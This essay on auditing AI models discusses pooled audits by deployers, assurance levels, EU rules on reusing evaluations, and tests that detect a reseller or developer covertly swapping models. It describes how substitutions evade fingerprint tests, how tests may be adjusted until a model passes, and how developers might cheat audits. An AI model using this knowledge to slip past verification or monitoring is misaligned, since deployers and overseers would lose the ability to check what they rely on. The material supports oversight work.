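A few large customers were enough to start each of these schemes. Nine institutions could run the early cloud audits, and H&M and Inditex were among the first to sign the Accord. Several large banks could similarly start a group to audit an AI model and let smaller deployers join later. The largest sellers of access to AI models would have a conflict of interest as members, though. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so they could lose more as investors from a harsh report than they gained from it as customers.

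A common standard let the customers plan one visit instead of forty. The Accord's engineers worked from a standard based on Bangladesh's building code, and the cloud group uses a list of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance now has a similar list for AI, with guidelines for auditors on areas such as access, logging and the separation of customers' data. Deployers could adopt this list now to check the developer's security.

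Deployers would find it harder to agree on how the model should behave. A law firm may accept a model that invents one citation in 1,000, because a clerk checks every citation, while a hospital may not accept the same error rate for drug doses. The cloud group's practice helps here, because its report sets out facts and each institution decides whether they are acceptable. Deployers who followed this practice would still have to agree on what to measure and how, which is difficult, but they would not have to agree on a pass mark.

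The 40 deployers look weakest in their power to withdraw business. A garment factory that lost every Accord customer might have to close. If each deployer spends $1 million a year on the model, together they spend $40 million, or about 0.06% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace. Even at $100 million each, the share would be only about 6%. A brand could also choose among thousands of factories, while a deployer that leaves one leading developer has only a handful of others to choose from, and may have no better audit of the next one.

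Banks got to audit Amazon and Microsoft because the law kept them from moving important work to a provider that refused, so a refusal could have lost the provider that work from the whole industry. Without the law, the banks probably couldn't have made either company agree. In an interview published by BaFin, the German financial regulator, an official says that cloud providers grant the financial sector far more contractual rights than they grant other sectors, including the right to audit. Customers in other sectors used the same technology from the same providers, but had no regulator insisting on those rights.

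An AI model that a European bank buys as an online service would probably count as a computing service under DORA. If so, and if the bank uses it for an important function, the contract should already include a right to audit the supplier. European banks and insurers could therefore start pooled audits of AI developers without a new law. They already have an association with the agreements and experience to organise them. Their own auditors know more about access controls than about testing models for deception, so they would need to bring in specialists, which the cloud group's rules allow.

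American banks have less support for demanding audits. ABA Banking Journal (2025) sets out recommendations that cloud providers give each bank direct access for an audit at least once a year, and it describes pooled audits as useful "if properly scoped", but providers don't have to follow these recommendations. Hospitals, law firms and carmakers mostly lack even recommendations, and would have to negotiate an audit clause in each contract. A legislature could help them by requiring AI developers to accept pooled audits from customers that use a model for critical work. This would cost taxpayers little, since the deployers would pay for the audits, and the developer would deal with one team of auditors instead of one from each customer.

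## Deciding what to rely on and what to check again

A hospital that takes part in a pooled audit, or downloads a published one, still has to decide what the findings mean for its own use of the model. It loses the saving from sharing if it repeats all the work, but if it relies on every finding, it may trust results that don't apply to hospitals. A regulator that accepts another country's audit has the same problem, and so does a bank, which stays responsible for whatever the auditors miss.

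### What carries over to another deployer

Findings about the model's weights or the developer's security usually matter to every customer. If auditors got a model to write working malware, anyone who deploys the same version has a model that can do so. If thieves can copy the weights, they can run the model without the developer's filters, regardless of who the developer's customers are.

When auditors look for a dangerous ability and don't find it, that result is less likely to hold in other settings. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but still enable harm when software lets it take many steps with outside tools. A deployer that connects the model to a web browser or a payment system may have built a system the auditors never tested.

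Error rates depend most on the deployer. A model that summarises typed English notes well may do badly with notes that mix two languages and a ward's own abbreviations.

| Finding in the audit | When it carries over | What the deployer should still test |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | Whenever the version is the same | Whether its own filters stop it |
| The model failed to do something dangerous | If the tools and the computing per answer are similar | Any tools it has added |
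| The developer's systems are secure | Until those systems change | Its own accounts and settings |
| The model makes few errors | If local cases resemble the test cases | A sample of its own cases |
| The model refuses harmful requests | If the instructions and filters are the same | Any instructions it has changed |

### Four steps before relying on a report

The deployer should first check that the audited version is the one it uses. The model's name isn't enough to establish this, because a developer may serve the same weights with different filters, tools or standing instructions (the system prompt), and may send some requests to another model. The deployer needs the exact version and settings from the audit to compare with its own.

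Next, it should check what the auditors left out. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list the risks examined, the exclusions and the reasons for them. If the auditors skipped biological weapons because they had no biologist, the reader learns little about the developer from the omission, but if they did so because the developer refused access without a good reason, the reader should suspect a problem.

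Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reassessing a company's management once or twice a year, but monitoring the behaviour of its online service continuously. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice, lists changes that oblige a developer to update its risk report, including further training, new tools, more computing per answer, new uses, a serious incident with the model or a similar one, and better methods of testing. A deployer can use the same list to judge whether an audit is out of date.

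Finally, the deployer should test whatever differs between the audit and its own use. If 300 randomly chosen cases from a hospital's files produce no error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At $150 a case, this test costs $45,000. If one of the 40 deployers gains $100,000 from the $2 million check and has already paid $50,000 towards it, it could just afford this local test, but not one ten times as large.

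Small differences in published scores rarely justify choosing one model over another. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87% may be no better.

### What each assurance level lets a reader conclude

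In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. A high level doesn't mean the model is safe, since a very thorough audit could find that its safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates below are rough.

| Level | Access and length | What a reader can conclude | What the reader still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
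|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Mostly outside access, for weeks or a few months | Standard tests of this system revealed no glaring problem | Most of what the developer told the auditors | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some inside access, internal records and staff interviews, for months | The developer did what it said it did, in the areas sampled | That the sample was typical and the developer wasn't hiding anything | $1 million or more |
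| AAL-3 (high) | Full access over several years | The findings are very likely true of the company as a whole | That nobody has compromised the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous verification, including of the hardware | The findings hold even if the developer tries hard to cheat | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

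The $2 million check would be at AAL-2 if the developer granted enough access. At that level, auditors also confirm that the developer has deployed the model they examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

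AAL-1 may be enough for a law firm that checks every citation by hand. A regulator that suspects a developer of lying needs at least AAL-3, because audits at the lower levels largely assume that the developer is honest. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit, so developer-funded audits, like those under the White House accord, can't rise above AAL-2.

Auditors could overstate the assurance level of their audits. Readers can check for this by comparing the stated level with the access the report describes. An audit labeled "moderate" is only AAL-1 if the auditors neither interviewed staff nor saw internal records.

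### When the European code lets a developer reuse an evaluation

Under the EU code, a developer may skip the outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to make this case separately for each risk, so it might be able to skip the evaluation for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The reference model must either have passed the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well, which usually means having built it. There must be no other good reason to think the risk is unacceptable.

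The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. It has no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

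A smaller, cheaper version of an assessed model could easily pass, but a new flagship usually couldn't, because developers release flagships to beat the old scores. The test seems a sensible way to avoid paying for the same evaluation twice. Its weakness is that older models can serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious fault in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. Deployers could spend those months relying on a comparison that no longer holds. They might not know about the comparison, because the code doesn't require a public summary for a model that qualifies this way. A deployer should therefore ask whether the developer evaluated this model or inferred its safety from another model and, if the latter, which one.

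### Showing that the model served is the model checked

An audit doesn't help a deployer that is unknowingly using a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37% when they bought it through the resellers. Failing the fingerprint test is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model was swapped, and these resellers were far less accountable than the large cloud companies. Still, a hospital that bought from one of them could have relied on a good audit of a model it wasn't using.

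A customer can look for such swaps from outside. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks the official service and the reseller the same questions, chosen near the limits of a model's knowledge. The test caught all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

That comparison can't show whether the developer has changed the official model since the audit. For deployers to check that, the auditor would have to record a fingerprint during the audit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests this kind of stored fingerprint on 16 models. With 250 requests per test, the results clearly separated honest services from substitutes in all 240 pairings.

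A dishonest seller may replace only some of the answers, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how unlikely each answer would be if it had come from that model. The auditor adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, such as how much randomness the seller allows, and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. A test of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees. When the seller replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time.

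In one set-up, however, the test never detected when 10% of the answers came from the model's previous release. This is worrying for anyone relying on an audit, because two releases of the same model are easy to mix up. The test also requires the model's weights, so a deployer can't use it on a closed model, although an auditor with enough access could. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on a model's answers often perform poorly against realistic attempts to disguise a swap.

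Secure hardware could give stronger proof. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype around a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The developer loads the model into it and the auditor loads the tests, so neither sees what the other loaded. The hardware computes a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and signs a record that links the hash to the test results. When a customer uses the model on similar hardware, each answer comes with a signed record showing that it came from the audited model.

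The prototype ran a small model and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics chips could cut the extra cost to about five times the normal price, but the secure chips available in 2025 could not split a large model between them. Customers would also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a matching hash doesn't cover filters or tools that run outside the protected area.

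*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits among the problems that still need technical research. Until such audits work at scale, deployers of closed models will depend mainly on their contracts. A good contract would name a fixed version, require notice before any change, and let the deployer repeat the auditor's fingerprint test.

### When a second check is worth buying

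Suppose an auditor finds 60% of a model's faults. A second auditor who is equally good and works independently will find 60% of the faults the first missed, so together they find 84%. If each relies on the other and independently finds only 40%, together they find 64%, hardly more than one careful auditor would find alone. If they run identical tests, the second auditor adds nothing and the total stays at 60%.

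In the example with 40 deployers, one check costs $2 million and is worth $4 million. If it finds 60% of the faults and all faults matter equally, each percentage point is worth about $67,000. A second independent check adds 24 points, worth $1.6 million, which is less than its $2 million cost. If both auditors relax, the second adds only 4 points, worth about $270,000. A second audit would have to find 75% of the faults the first one missed to cover its cost. A specialist in an area that the first auditor neglected might manage that.

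If the deployers gained $500,000 each, as in another version of the example, the 24 points would be worth $8 million, far more than a second check would cost. So a second check makes sense mainly where mistakes are very costly or where the new auditor will examine things the first one did not.

Experiments support the worry that people relax when someone else is checking. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half knew that a robot had already checked the boards. In the last part of the experiment, those working alone found 4.2 defects on average, compared with 3.3 for those working with the robot. Professional auditors may relax less because they have reputations to protect.

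Checkers can miss the same faults even when all of them work carefully. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases. AI models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two auditors who use AI to grade a model's answers may therefore overlook the same faults, even if they use different AI models to do the grading.

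These studies don't show how much two AI auditors would overlap, but they suggest that 84% is optimistic. The buyer can improve the odds by giving the auditors different methods and keeping each auditor's findings from the other until both have reported.

Repeating the same tests often exposes mistakes in how the original team ran or scored them, while an assessor with its own methods can find risks that the developer never considered, according to a report by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum bases this on its members' practice and gives no measurements. Repetition also shows whether the first auditor did the work at all, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. Repeating a fifth of the $2 million check would cost about $400,000. If the prospect of repetition kept the auditor at 60% instead of 40%, the 20 points saved would be worth about $1.3 million. That would be a much better purchase for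 the 40 deployers than a second full audit.

### What evaluators should publish

Other organisations can avoid repeating an evaluation only if they can tell what the evaluators did. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, written for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that evaluators who adjust a test along the way should record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. Without that record, readers can't tell whether the test was adjusted until the model passed.

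But publishing the questions can ruin the test, because developers may train later models on them. Evaluators can plant "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that help detect this later. ISED thinks the risk falls substantially only if a large part of the questions is withheld, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The withheld questions also help show whether a model has learned the published ones, as SecureBio's private tasks do.

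Some results are dangerous to share, such as a working method for getting past a model's filters. ISED therefore suggests different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get the overall results and an outline of the method. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more under controls, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix the faults. Deployers don't fit clearly into any of these groups. One solution would be to let a deployer's own auditor see the private questions under a confidentiality agreement, so that the auditor can test the deployer's version without writing new questions.

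Evaluators also expose their questions to the developer whenever they send them to the developer's service. Under the EU code, developers may not train on those questions or on the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. The code also requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access after release. Developers can normally delay those evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

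### Who is liable when an audit misleads

Liability for AI evaluations is still unsettled, so courts would probably start from older cases about accountants, which give little protection to someone who merely read the report.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on audited accounts that turned out to be false. New York's highest court held that the accountants could be liable to the lender for fraud, but not for ordinary carelessness. It feared that one slip could expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords similarly held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. But many American states allow claims from a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on the work.

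Courts have disagreed about the liability of safety certifiers. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

The accountants' fear applies to AI audits too. If a careless $2 million audit cost each of 40 deployers $500,000, their claims would total $20 million, ten times the fee. An auditor facing that risk would charge more, limit its liability by contract or turn down the work. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, provided the protection leaves no gap in liability. That seems fairer to deployers than the June draft in Congress, under which a merely careless auditor would face little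 liability to the victims of a catastrophe.

Liability also gives deployers a reason to pay for an audit that they could read for free. An auditor can publish a report for everyone but accept a duty of care only to the deployers named in the contract, with liability capped at an agreed limit. Accountants already use similar "reliance letters", which let a named third party rely on their work. A deployer that reads the report without such a letter should assume that it will bear any loss caused by the auditor's carelessness.
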